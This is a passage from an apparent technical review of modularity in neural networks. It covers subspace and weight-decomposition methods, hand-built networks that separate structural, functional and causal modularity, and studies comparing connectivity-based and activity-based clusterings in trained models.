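For recurrent networks, they freeze the weights and train *Q* together with two linear readouts, one for each task. Each readout receives only its own block and has to produce the correct answers for its task. To test whether the network relies on these blocks, they run it on new trials. At every time step, they transform the activations with *Q*, set one block to zero, and transform the result back.

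They score the result with a double dissociation index, which is the smaller of the two intended losses in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended ones, or zero if the difference is negative. Intended losses of 30 and 25 percentage points with unintended losses of 2 and 1 would give 0.25 − 0.02 = 0.23.

The main experiment used networks with 256 recurrent units. Each network was trained on 11 laboratory tasks until its accuracy exceeded 95% on all of them. Some networks used softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU, and others used tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. Earlier research had found clusters of specialized units in softplus networks but not in tanh networks. The table gives the index for two tasks with little in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli.

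| How the blocks are chosen | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Units ranked by task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Invertible matrix | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, searching for a better grouping of units raised the index only to 0.08. The two tasks were separable in both types of network, but only the softplus networks kept them in separate units. This is probably because softplus gives an output near zero when a unit's input is well below zero, so rotating the activations away from the units' axes would change the computation. Tanh is almost a straight line near zero (an input of 0.2 gives 0.197), so rotating small activations barely changes the computation.

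A second experiment used ten tanh networks whose task was to report either the motion or the colour of moving dots, depending on a cue. Invertible matrices separated the two judgements, but groups of units and rotations did not. The table gives average accuracy, where guessing would score 50%.

| Block removed | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 87% |
| Motion | 51% | 84% |
| Colour | 85% | 56% |
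| Residual | 72% | 72% |

The first three rows show a clear double dissociation. The last row shows that both judgements also depend on activity outside the two modules. Saha and colleagues also found the single direction that best predicted the motion and the one that best predicted the colour. Removing either changed accuracy by less than half a point, so information could be read from a direction without the network depending on it.

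That matters for their tests on vision and language models. The paper's abstract says the functions in these models dissociate under ablation, but the tests measured retrieval, which shows only what information a subspace contains. For the vision models, the researchers redrew photographs in the styles of different paintings. They trained *Q* so that images with the same content would have similar activations in one block, and images with the same style would have similar activations in another.

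On 10,000 new images, they found each image's 99 nearest neighbours within each block. In Swin-Base, a vision transformer, the style block's neighbours shared the image's style 16.1 times as often as the content block's neighbours did, and the content block's neighbours shared its content 5.3 times as often as the style block's did. These ratios were 7.2 and 2.6 with rotations, and only 1.1 and 1.0 with groups of units. ResNets were the main exception, retrieving style weakly with every kind of *Q*.

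In language models, the two functions were syntax and meaning. Given a sentence, one block should find other sentences with the same grammatical pattern, and the other block should find paraphrases. For each kind of match, Saha and colleagues subtracted the other block's success rate from the appropriate block's, then divided the difference by the appropriate block's rate. A score of 0 means the appropriate block had no advantage, and 1 means the other block never succeeded. In GPT-2 XL, the syntax and meaning scores for the single nearest neighbour were both 0 with groups of units, 0.85 and 0.48 with rotations, and 0.95 and 0.79 with invertible matrices.

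These results show that the information is much easier to separate by direction than by unit, but not whether the models use it separately. Saha and colleagues suggest testing this by removing the content subspace and checking whether a vision model loses its ability to recognize objects but can still judge textures.

### Pieces of the weights

In the superposition example, weights can separate the two features that share one hidden unit, although subspaces of activations cannot. Removing the weight from x₂ to that unit leaves h = x₁, so the first output is always correct and the second is always zero. Parameter decomposition, which Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues developed in 2025, extends this idea by treating pieces of the weights as the parts of a network.

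Their first method looks for pieces that add up to the original weights. It also requires that the network need as few of them as possible on any given input, and that each piece be as simple as possible. Together, these requirements narrow the choice of basis. The first layer of the rotated network above is a matrix that splits into two simple pieces in many ways, including these:

| Split | First piece | Second piece |
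|---|---|---|
| By hidden unit | Everything that leads into h₁ | Everything that leads into h₂ |
| By input | Everything that leads out of x₁ | Everything that leads out of x₂ |

If x₂ is zero, the split by hidden unit still needs both pieces, but the split by input needs only the first. The method would therefore select the split by input, which recovers the two original channels, as long as one input is often zero while the other is not. If both inputs were always active, counting pieces would not favor either split.

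A later version from the same year uses only pieces that read one direction and write one direction. It trains a predictor to estimate which pieces matter for each input, then shrinks the others by random amounts and requires the output to stay nearly the same. The random amounts guard against pieces that look unimportant only because their effects cancel when they are removed together.

The 2025 experiments used small networks, mostly ones whose parts the researchers already knew. Bushnaq and colleagues' 2026 study of a small language model is better evidence that the approach works on a network whose parts nobody chose. Even in that study, a single piece is usually much smaller than a module for a task, so anyone looking for modules would still have to choose whether to group the pieces by their connections, their activity or the effects of removing them.

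### Can a free choice of basis find modules anywhere?

Allowing any set of directions makes modules easier to find, perhaps too easy. Suppose the first unit's activation is *a* + *b* and the second's is 0.01*b*. The two signals almost completely overlap, but we can recover *b* by multiplying the second activation by 100, then subtract it from the first to get *a*. A test that allows any invertible matrix would therefore count the signals as perfectly separated, even though noise of only 0.01 in the second unit would cause an error of 1 in both recovered signals. In some of their vision experiments, Saha and colleagues found matrices that stretched some directions about 10,000 times as much as others, but they also found separation with matrices that stretched directions much more evenly.

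They ran several controls to test whether this freedom was enough to produce modules. In the networks that judged motion and colour, the trained matrices had an average index of 0.26. Random matrices with the same amounts of stretching averaged 0.001, and matrices trained on shuffled answers averaged 0.01. The shuffled-answer comparison is easy to pass, however, because a network that never learned those answers has no part that produces them.

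Pairs of real tasks that share a computation are a harder test of whether a flexible *Q* can separate any two tasks. The networks with 11 tasks could compare two stimuli shown either together or separated by a delay. For this pair of tasks, the highest index that any invertible matrix achieved was 0.05 in softplus networks and 0 in tanh networks. Similarly, in a vision test with handwritten digits drawn in 100 styles, the method separated content from style but not from the category of digit, which the content determines.

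These failures are good evidence that the method does not find modules everywhere. But Saha and colleagues trained a new *Q* for each pair of tasks. The directions that separate a task from one partner may differ from those that separate it from another, so the results don't yet give a single partition of the network. A single *Q* that separated several unrelated tasks at once, each in its own block, would be much stronger evidence that the modules are part of the network's structure rather than a product of which tasks are compared.

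## Constructed networks that satisfy one definition and fail another

Structure, function and causal separability each have their own tests. We can build small networks by hand and score each on all three to find out whether passing one test guarantees passing another.

The parts of each network below are groups of units. The n-cut measures structural modularity. It is 0 when no connection leaves a group and about 1 when two equal groups are no more separate than expected by chance. A network meets the functional definition if each group's activity follows one task or sub-task and not the other. It meets the causal definition if removing each group impairs a different task. The functional test uses activity alone so that it stays distinct from ablation.

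### Five small networks

A shop has eleven light sensors and eleven movement sensors, each either on (1) or off (0). One group of units decides whether it is day, which it takes to mean that most of the light sensors are on. If *L* of them are on, the group computes:

- p = ReLU(*L* − 5)
- q = ReLU(*L* − 6)
- day = p − q

With eight sensors on, p is 3, q is 2 and the answer is 1. With four on, all three values are 0. A separate group processes the movement sensors in the same way and sends its answer, "busy", to the second output. Suppose day and night are equally common and the shop is busy half the time, whatever the hour. Setting either group to zero then lowers accuracy on its own task by 50 percentage points without affecting the other task, and the shop monitor passes all three tests.

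Now suppose the second output should report whether anything is unusual, meaning people in the shop at night or nobody there by day. One extra connection, with a weight of −1, is enough:

unusual = |busy − day|

The bars mean that the output unit ignores the sign. The linked monitor has 50 connections of strength 1, and only one of them crosses between the groups. The n-cut is 1/49 + 1/51 = 0.04, and *Q* is 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.5 for two groups. Individual units also remain specialised. The light group responds only to light, and no unit in the movement group is more active on average by day than by night. (A probe could still decode the time of day by comparing "busy" with the output.) But setting the light group to zero makes the second output equal "busy", which is right at night and wrong by day, so accuracy on the second task falls from 100% to 50%. Replacing the light group's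 output with its average, or with its value on a random input, reduces accuracy by the same amount.

The averaged twins are two copies of the eight-weight network from the start of this reference. Each has its own copy of the inputs, and their outputs are averaged outside the network. With inputs 3 and 1, each copy outputs 6 and 2. No connection joins the copies, so the n-cut is 0, but matching units have the same activation on every input. Setting one copy to zero halves the averages to 3 and 1, which impairs both jobs equally.

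The network with an idle face unit receives two signals from earlier layers. One, x₁, is 1 if a photograph contains a face, and the other, x₂, is 1 if it contains a car. Two mixed units do all the work:

- g₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- g₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1)
- face output = 0.5g₁ + 0.5g₂ − 0.5
- car output = 0.5g₁ − 0.5g₂ + 0.5

Two more units, f = ReLU(x₁) and c = ReLU(x₂), have no outgoing connections. f responds only to faces, and c only to cars. Removing f or c does not change either output, while removing g₁ and g₂ makes both outputs constant.

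A cued calculator adds or subtracts two numbers between 0 and 10, with the larger number first. Cue c₁ is 1 for addition, and cue c₂ is 1 for subtraction.

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 10c₁ − 10c₂ − 10)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 10c₁ + 10c₂ − 10)
- y = h₁ + h₂

With inputs 3 and 1, the addition cue gives h₁ = 4 and h₂ = 0, and the subtraction cue gives h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 2. Each hidden unit is active on only one task, and setting it to zero ruins only that task. Replacing its activation with its average over both tasks would also add the same amount to every answer on the other task. Yet the graph has no clusters. Each of the other five units connects equally strongly to h₁ and h₂, so half of its connection strength crosses between the groups whichever one it joins. No division into two groups has an n-cut below 1.

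| Network | Groups | Structure | Function | Causal separability | Inference it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop monitor | Light, movement | Yes (n-cut 0) | Yes | Yes | That the three properties exclude one another |
| Averaged twins | The two copies | Yes (n-cut 0) | No | No | From separate wiring to separate jobs |
| Linked monitor | Light, movement | Yes (n-cut 0.04) | Yes | No | From sparse wiring to independence |
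| Idle face unit | f, c and the rest | No (all connections of f and c leave their groups) | Yes, for f and c | No | From selectivity to a causal role |
| Cued calculator | h₁, h₂ | No (n-cut 1) | Yes | Yes | From tangled wiring to tangled tasks |

### All eight combinations

Three properties are logically independent if every combination of having and lacking them is possible. The table contains five of the eight combinations. A network with eight weights provides a sixth, because it fails all three tests when its hidden units are treated as the parts.

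In the network for the seventh combination, one light sensor feeds h₁, another feeds h₂, and the two sensors always agree. One output is h₁ ("it is day") and the other is 1 − h₂ ("it is night"). The two chains are not connected, and removing either hidden unit spoils only its own output. But the hidden units always have the same activation, so their activity shows no specialization. The network for the eighth combination instead has ten sensors that always agree, all connected to both hidden units with weights of 1, and the weights to the outputs are reduced to 0.1. The hidden activations still match and the outputs are still separable, but the lowest n-cut is now 0.99.

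The last two examples work only if function is judged by activity. If a part's function is instead what it contributes to a task, as Cummins proposed, then groups whose removal impairs different tasks have different functions by definition. Causal separability would then imply functional modularity, but the reverse would need further argument.

A constructed network can disprove the claim that two properties always occur together. Whether they usually do in trained networks has to be tested empirically, and the answer depends on which property is being inferred from which.

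### From separate wiring to separate jobs

When engineers average the outputs of several networks trained on the same task, they create a system with separate parts that do the same job. Designers also build networks with separate modules that they hope will specialize. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022) tested such networks on data that followed several rules. Solutions with one module per rule existed and performed well, but ordinary training did not find them, often even when the network was told explicitly which rule applied. Specialization got worse as the number of rules grew.

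Many large language models now contain separate modules of this kind. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many parallel MLPs, called experts, which have no connections to one another within a layer. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes the experts as fine-grained specialists, some of which join word fragments, while others continue a phrase after "and" or "but" or retrieve knowledge of a particular subject. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) found a looser division, in which each expert handles several subject areas. Experts with an unusually large share of the units selective for one area also tended to receive more of that area's text, with typical rank correlations between 0.37 and 0.67.

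The router probably explains much of the difference between the experts and the averaged twins, because it gives the experts different data to learn from, whereas the twins have the same inputs and targets. Separate wiring is therefore weak evidence of separate jobs unless the groups receive different training signals or no group is large enough to do the whole job. Béna and Goodman found that specialization rose steadily with structural modularity in a network they designed for the purpose, but that moderately high structural modularity could occur with almost no specialization.

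### From sparse wiring to independence

Adding sensors can make the linked monitor look as modular as we like when measured by n-cut. With 101 sensors of each type instead of 11, and thresholds of 50 and 51, its n-cut falls from 0.04 to 0.005, but removing the light group still lowers performance on the second task by 50 points. The n-cut falls because each extra sensor adds to its group's total strength, which makes the link a smaller share of that total. In both versions, the link still supplies half of the incoming strength at the output unit it connects to.

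Watson and Pollack, in *Modular Interdependency in Complex Dynamical Systems*, make a similar point about Simon's theory with a model of four genes in two modules. Each gene is either high or low, and its chance of being high at the next step is the share of its incoming connections that come from high genes, itself included. Suppose 80% of each gene's input comes from its own module. If both genes in the other module are low, a module with two low genes never changes, while one with two high genes has only a 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% chance of staying that way at the next step. If both genes in the other module are high, these figures swap. The weaker links between modules therefore determine which state of a module is most stable.

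Some independence remains, because the most stable state is always "both low" or "both high". Watson and Pollack call a module separable if its preferred state is the same whatever the other modules do. If the preferred state can vary, but only among some of the possible states, the module is decomposable but not separable. They argue that people usually confuse the two when they talk about modules, and that a car's engine, for instance, is clearly a module even though how it works depends on the rest of the car.

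Decisive narrow links seem likely in trained networks wherever one part makes a yes-or-no decision that changes what another part should do, though it is hard to say how common they are. For example, one part of a language model might detect the word "not" while another part judges whether a review is favourable, and a single bit from the detector would reverse the judgement.

There is firmer evidence that a few connections can have a large effect. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set to zero the individual weights that earlier researchers had identified as critical in OLMo-1B, a language model with 1.28 billion parameters. Its perplexity, which rises as its predictions get worse, increased 3,663-fold, and its accuracy on four-choice questions fell to 27%, close to guessing. These weights are unusually large and removing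 them damages the model in general, unlike the link in the shop. But size alone did not reliably identify critical weights. In five other models, removing weights chosen only by size had no measurable effect.

The inference would hold if the crossing links made up a small share of what every unit receives and later units responded smoothly, without enlarging small differences. Simon's building meets both conditions because heat flow is linear and only evens out temperatures. A researcher can check the first condition from the weights and typical activations, but checking the second requires altering the input to a group and observing the effect, which is already a test of causal separability.

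### From selectivity to a causal role

A completely idle unit is probably rare after training. If the output of unit f isn't used, its incoming weights don't affect the network's error, so a penalty on weight size would gradually shrink them to zero. Partly idle units are much more common.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count the shapes in an image. In its final layers, a simple classifier could predict the count with over 90% accuracy from the tokens of the patches that contained shapes. Yet replacing these tokens with the corresponding ones from an image with a different count did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the classifier did much worse, but the same swap could change the answer from one to two. They suggest that by the final layers attention no longer passes this information to the token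 that gives the answer. If so, the late tokens are like the unit f in that they carry information the network does not use.

Language models also contain features that a probe uses but the model does not. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared the features that a probe relied on with those that the model used. Ablating features used by both changed the model's output substantially more often than ablating the same number of features used only by the probe, or the same number of random features.

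Selective units can also fail because they matter to too many tasks. In the recurrent networks that Saha and colleagues trained with tanh units, 30% of the units counted as specialized for one of two unrelated tasks. Ablating them harmed the other task too much, so grouping these units by task variance produced no double dissociation.

Selectivity can still help predict a unit's importance. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) measured accuracy on each class separately and found, for example, that removing a unit selective for beds greatly damaged the recognition of scenes with beds. Earlier ablation experiments on image classifiers had seemed to show little relation between a unit's class selectivity and its importance, but they measured overall accuracy. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reviews further evidence that removing a unit can impair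 particular classes, but notes that the impaired class is not always the one for which the unit is selective.

Studies disagree about whether untrained networks contain face units. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* reported an average of 250 face-selective units in networks with random weights. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain*, found none in 20 untrained networks when they set a much stricter threshold and checked the units on new images. With a lenient threshold they found some, but the units' preference for faces often did not carry over to other images. The stricter test seems better. The disagreement shows how easily a loose definition of "selective" picks out units with no function, since it treats a unit that slightly prefers faces the same as one that responds only to faces.

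It is also a mistake to dismiss a unit because its activity hardly fluctuates. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) measured each unit's contribution in a small recurrent network by removing it from many combinations of units and averaging the effect. One such unit made a large contribution because later steps amplified its activity.

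Selectivity implies a causal role if later layers use the unit's output and no other unit can replace it. Removing one unit at a time is not enough to test both conditions, as the duplicate wheel detectors show. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) found that removing any one, two or three of a particular set of four units did mild harm in each of two small Llama models, but removing all four multiplied the model's perplexity by at least 100,000. We can be sure a unit has no causal role only if, like f, it has no path to the network's output.

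### From tangled wiring to tangled tasks

The cued calculator is the least artificial of the five networks, because training alone can produce its mechanism. In *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2022) trained a fully connected network with one hidden layer to judge either the horizontal or the vertical position of a blob, depending on a cue. When the two tasks alternated at random, the weights from the two cues to the hidden units became opposed in sign, as in the calculator, and 20% of the hidden units came to serve only one task each. When the network learned one task and then the other, no such units formed and it forgot the first task. Separation by cue therefore depends on how the network is trained as well as on the tasks.

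Larger recurrent networks also separate computations without separate wiring. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, removing one cluster of units affected only tasks with a delayed response, and changed the network's behaviour during the response but not during the stimulus.

The same pattern occurs in gene networks. Verd, Monk and Jaeger (2019), in *Modularity, criticality, and evolvability of a developmental gene regulatory network*, studied four genes that help divide a fly embryo into segments. The genes regulate one another so densely that their network has no structural clusters. But in each of three regions of the embryo, the researchers could remove a different gene from their model with little effect. The remaining trios behave differently from one another. Towards the front of the embryo, the boundaries of the zone where each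 gene is active stay fixed, while towards the back these zones shift forwards over time. Position in the embryo acts like the cue in the calculator, but the trios share genes, so they do not partition the network. Verd and colleagues also describe a computer search for gene networks with two behaviours. A few used entirely separate genes for each behaviour and others used the same genes and links for both, but most fell in between.

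Part of the problem, as in the eight-weight network, is that the graph ignores signs. The calculator's two cues reach h₁ with weights of 10 and −10 and h₂ with weights of −10 and 10, which look identical in the graph. Ostojic and Fusi (2023), in *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, describe an alternative that groups units by their full pattern of incoming and outgoing weights. Under this method, h₁ and h₂ would be different types of unit. The method can also find structure that selectivity misses. In networks that must report one of two features depending on context, large initial output weights leave each unit's response to the features random. Two populations with different weight patterns still pass on different features.

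Keeping the signs would not settle everything, because the calculator can also be rewired without changing any of its hidden activations. Exactly one cue is always on, so these formulas give the same results as before:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 20c₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 20c₁)

Each hidden unit now connects only to the cue that switches it off, and the n-cut falls from 1 to 0.13. The clusters are still misleading because they group the addition unit with the subtraction cue.

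Which version training favours depends on the penalty. An L2 penalty favours the tangled one, because four weights of 10 have a smaller sum of squares (400) than two weights of 20 (800). A penalty on the number of connections would favour the other. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) report results consistent with this in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, where they trained fully connected networks on five related arithmetic tasks. With an L1 penalty, the subnetworks they extracted for each task were small and kept nearly all of the full network's accuracy. With an L2 penalty, the subnetworks were much larger and less accurate. The early layers remained largely shared in both cases. Inferring tangled tasks from tangled wiring is therefore most reasonable for networks whose training penalized keeping any connection, because the remaining connections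 are probably in use.

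## How far connectivity-based and function-based clusterings agree

Hand-built networks show that structural and functional modules can differ. Researchers can test how often this happens in trained networks by grouping the same units twice, once by their connections and once by their behaviour, and measuring how well the two groupings match.

### Comparing two partitions

Suppose a recurrent network has eight hidden units. Units 1 to 4 all connect to one another, as do units 5 to 8, and no connection joins the two sets. Units 1, 2, 5 and 6 are active only in task A, and the other four only in task B, so each connected set contains two units for each task. Clustering the units by their connections gives the groups 1–4 and 5–8. If we instead link units that are active in the same task, the groups are 1, 2, 5, 6 and 3, 4, 7, 8. Each division has a modularity score *Q* of 0.5 on its own graph,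 the highest possible for two groups.

The names of the groups are arbitrary, so the Rand index compares pairs of units instead. Eight units make 28 pairs. Both partitions put 4 of these pairs together (1 and 2, for example) and both keep 8 apart, so they agree on 12 of 28, or 43%. But if we kept the group sizes and shuffled the units, the average agreement would be 51%. The adjusted Rand index corrects for this:

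(agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.429 − 0.510) / (1 − 0.510) = −0.17

Identical partitions score 1 and random ones average 0. The lowest possible score for two even splits of eight units is −0.17, so these two clean divisions disagree as much as possible. Hubert and Arabie described the index in 1985, and it is common in brain research. *The Genetic and Environmental Architecture of the Human Functional Connectome* (2026), for example, uses it to compare groupings of brain regions.

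Normalized mutual information (NMI) measures how much a unit's group in one partition reveals about its group in the other, divided by the average information in the two partitions. It is 1 for identical partitions. In the example it is 0, because a unit from 1–4 is equally likely to belong to either task. Plain NMI is not corrected for chance, and random even splits of eight units average 0.11, so an NMI value means little without the average for shuffled groups as a baseline.

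### Clusters from weights and from activity

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, clustered the units of image classifiers by both connectivity and function. They built one graph from the weights, as in Filan and colleagues' earlier study, and another that linked each pair of units by the squared rank correlation of their activations before ReLU. They used spectral clustering to divide each graph into 16 groups, or 32 for networks trained on ImageNet. They then split each group by layer and compared each part with 19 random sets of the same number of units from the same layer.

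They tested whether a piece was important by removing it and measuring the loss of accuracy. They also tested whether it was coherent, meaning that its units work on related things. One test of coherence was whether removing the piece reduced accuracy on some classes of image much more than on others. Another used feature visualization, which adjusts an image's pixels to activate the whole piece as strongly as possible. If a single image can strongly activate all the units, they probably detect related features.

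To combine the results, the team converted each piece's rank among its random counterparts into a percentile *p*, with low values for the most important or coherent pieces. They then averaged −log *p*, which would be about 0.98 by chance. The table shows the results for clusters found in the whole network at once.

| Network | Graph | Loss of accuracy | Difference between classes | Visualization |
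|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, digits | Weights | 2.13 | 0.91 | 1.32 |
| | Activity | 1.46 | 1.00 | 1.34 |
| Small convolutional, digits | Weights | 1.29 | 0.84 | 1.10 |
| | Activity | 1.73 | 0.70 | 1.09 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Weights | 1.50 | 2.12 | 1.46 |
| | Activity | 1.40 | 0.97 | 2.34 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | Weights | 2.54 | 0.49 | 1.72 |
| | Activity | 1.89 | 0.63 | 1.82 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | Weights | 1.42 | 1.13 | – |
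| | Activity | 1.30 | 0.92 | – |

Pieces from both graphs scored above chance on importance, but the score gives most weight to pieces more important than nearly all their random counterparts, so a few such pieces can raise it. In VGG-16, removing a typical piece from the weight graph did about one and a half times as much damage as removing a random set. In the CIFAR-10 network, removing a typical piece did less damage than removing a random set, even though the score was above chance.

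The results for classes were mostly null. Across all 20 combinations of network and clustering method, removing a typical piece had a more even effect on the classes than removing a random set, so the 2.12 in the table must come from a minority of pieces. A further test of whether the network confidently assigned the optimized images to one class also found almost nothing. Hod and colleagues conclude that the clusters perform coherent sub-tasks that are not specific to a class. That is plausible, since many classes share textures and shapes.

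The visualization test favours the activity graph, because units with correlated activations are likely to respond to the same images. Building the weight graph doesn't require running the network, so its result of 1.72 for VGG-16 is better evidence that connectivity predicts function.

Hod and colleagues found no clear difference between the scores of the two kinds of clustering. Clusterings with similar scores can still find different groups, as in the eight-unit example, where the two partitions get equal scores but disagree completely. Similar scores do show that the weights contain some information about function.

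### What drives a unit and what it drives

Lange and colleagues compared the membership of the groups directly. They trained 270 networks on handwritten digits, nine for each of 30 settings of dropout, L1 penalty and L2 penalty. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 units. They discarded the 21 networks that were less than 80% accurate, which left 249.

Function-based clustering can group units by upstream or downstream similarity. Two units are similar upstream if inputs drive them in similar ways, and similar downstream if they affect the output in similar ways. Suppose two units both detect a loop at the top of a digit, but one raises the network's score for "8" and the other raises its score for "9". They are similar upstream but different downstream. A third unit that detects a straight stem and also raises the score for "9" is similar to the second unit only downstream.

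| Measure | Family | Two units are similar if |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | Upstream | their activations vary together from image to image |
| Input sensitivity | Upstream | changes to the same pixels affect both |
| Output sensitivity | Downstream | changes to either affect the same outputs |
| Second derivative of the error | Downstream | the effect of changing one depends on the other |

Each measure also has a version that adjusts for the units' overall scale, which makes eight measures in all. For each measure and layer, the team searched for the partition of the layer's 64 units with the highest *Q*, which gave eight partitions per layer. The partitions rarely had more than six groups.

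The upstream measures generally agreed with one another about which units belong together, and so did the downstream measures, but the two families agreed little with each other. This result held across several ways of comparing partitions. Lange and colleagues had expected all eight measures to be broadly consistent.

Both families of measures are functional, so they do not differ as function differs from wiring. Upstream measures capture what a unit responds to, while the other family captures what it contributes to the output. Task variance and Hod and colleagues' activity graph are both upstream measures, so the units in a module found with them may not affect the output in the same way.

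The team ran the same analysis on 500 untrained networks and found the split there too. This is expected, because an untrained unit's incoming and outgoing weights are unrelated random numbers. More surprisingly, training narrowed the gap only slightly. Training produced the agreement among the upstream measures, but much of the agreement among the downstream measures existed before training, probably because those measures all depend on the same later weights.

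Dropout raised *Q* more than either penalty did, especially for upstream measures, although Lange and colleagues had predicted that dropout would lower *Q*. The number of clusters hardly changed, but the units within each cluster became near-copies of one another, presumably so that one could replace another that was dropped. This may also explain why dropout made the weights more clustered in Filan and colleagues' networks. A layer made of five sets of copies has a high *Q*, but the copies are backups, like the duplicate wheel detectors, and Lange and colleagues say this increase has little to do with the ordinary meaning of "module".

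The main limitation is that recognizing digits may not divide naturally into sub-tasks, in which case there were no real modules for the two families to agree on. Repeating the study on networks that learn several distinct tasks would be a fairer test.

### Links between attention heads

Li and colleagues compared structural and functional links between attention heads in transformers. They defined a functional link as the correlation across tokens between the sizes of two heads' outputs, and preferred a version that first removes the variation explained by the overall size of the residual stream. They then calculated how closely the two kinds of link correspond across pairs of heads in different layers.

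Overall, connectivity-based and function-based links hardly correspond. The average correlation between them was −0.03 in GPT-2 small, 0.00 in Pythia-160M and 0.08 in Llama-3.1-8B, but it varied between layers. In Pythia, it was 0.40 in the first third of the layers and −0.07 in the last. In Llama, it fell from 0.17 to 0.01 between the same thirds, while in GPT-2 it was 0.20 in both the middle and last thirds. Even a correlation of 0.40 means that one kind of link accounts for only 16% of the variation in the other.

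Such low figures have ordinary explanations. The model may not use a strong structural link on the text tested, and two heads without a link may be active together because they respond to the same tokens. The size of a head's output also does not indicate its content.

Shared weights did predict similar activity in Llama-3.1-8B. Each set of four heads uses the same weights to produce its keys and values, which determine what a head can match and copy. The average strength of the correlation in activity was 0.36 between heads in the same set and 0.18 between heads in different sets of the same layer. When Li and colleagues divided the heads into communities by activity alone, an average of 79.5% of a set's heads fell in the same community, compared with 68.5% after shuffling. But heads in the same layer have no connections to one another. Those in a set behave alike because they read the stream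 through the same weights, so the agreement is between shared design and upstream similarity.

Li and colleagues also compared the communities with causal roles. Earlier researchers had used interventions to assign seven roles to the 26 heads that help GPT-2 small complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. The communities' NMI with these roles was 0.41 using plain correlations and 0.37 using the preferred version, compared with about 0.17 when the roles were shuffled. Correcting for chance, as the adjusted Rand index does, lowers these scores to about 0.29 and 0.24. Communities based on activity therefore match causal roles better than chance, but far from completely.

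It may be wrong to expect clusters based on connections to match functional roles perfectly. The copying community in Wang's weight-based map of GPT-2 also contains two of the three name movers, which have a different function. Heads that carry out successive steps of a computation need strong links but have different functions. Clustering by connection tends to group these heads, while clustering by functional similarity tends to separate them, even if the network consists of cleanly separated pipelines.

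### Communities in the residual stream

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) looked for communities among the residual stream coordinates of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. They linked each coordinate to the 20 others it correlated with most strongly across 1,000 text samples. This gave between 6 and 87 communities at each point in the network.

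They compared these communities with the Jacobian of each block, a table of how a small change to any coordinate before the block alters every coordinate after it. If the communities reflect how influence flows, replacing each entry with the average for its pair of communities should preserve more of the table than using random groups of the same sizes. It did, but the effect was strongest in OLMo before any training, where all 32 layers passed the test.

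The agreement between correlation and influence is therefore partly a product of the architecture, probably because an untrained block adds little to the stream. Each coordinate then mostly influences itself, and the communities before and after the block are nearly the same. Fernando and Guitchounts recommend that anyone who reports communities in a network's activity also analyse an untrained copy.

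Another relationship did depend on training. Some coordinates have links spread across several communities, and the team tested whether the next block amplifies changes to these more than changes to other coordinates. In OLMo, it did so in none of the 32 layers before training, 14 partway through and 24 at the end, although the average effect was moderate. In Gemma, the relationship held in only 4 of 42 layers and was reversed in 13. The OLMo results count somewhat against treating its communities as separate parts, because changes to the coordinates that bridge them have the largest effects.

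These findings have two limitations. The communities depend on the stream's arbitrary axes. The Jacobians also describe how a block processes a single token by itself, so they leave out what attention brings in from the rest of the text.

### Training only the matching community

If a community of parts holds a skill, training that community should be a good way to improve the skill. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) tested this on Llama, Llama-Chat and Vicuna, each with about 7 billion parameters. Each part was a whole weight matrix, such as the one that produces the queries in a given attention layer.

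The communities came from a chain of measurements:

1. ChatGPT judged which of 53 skills, such as planning or empathy, were necessary to answer questions from 174 multiple-choice datasets.
2. For each dataset, the team pruned the model and recorded what share of each matrix survived, giving less weight to datasets on which pruning changed accuracy more.
3. They combined these results to estimate how much each matrix mattered for each skill.
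4. They linked matrices that mattered for the same skills and divided the resulting graph into communities.

They also linked skills that relied on the same matrices, and compared the resulting communities of skills with four categories from cognitive science: memory and attention, executive function, language, and social cognition. The adjusted Rand index was between about −0.05 and 0.08, no better than chance. The models do not seem to divide skills the way psychologists do, although errors in ChatGPT's labels could also explain the low scores.

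Bhandari and colleagues chose datasets whose skills matched those of a community, then trained only that community, a random set of matrices of the same size, or all the matrices. Training the matching community changed the weights most, but did not give significantly higher accuracy than training the random set. Training all the matrices gave the highest accuracy.

This is good evidence against using these communities to target training, but weaker evidence that the skills have no location. The random sets replaced each matrix with one of the same type a layer or two away, and neighbouring layers may do similar work. A model may also learn a skill most easily in a different place from where it already performs it. Removing a community and measuring which skills get worse would test more directly whether the skills have a location.

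### Disagreement that comes from the method

The difference Lange and colleagues found between upstream and downstream clusterings is hard to attribute to the clustering algorithm, because they used the same algorithm on the same layers and changed only the similarity measure. Other apparent disagreements and agreements are less certain.

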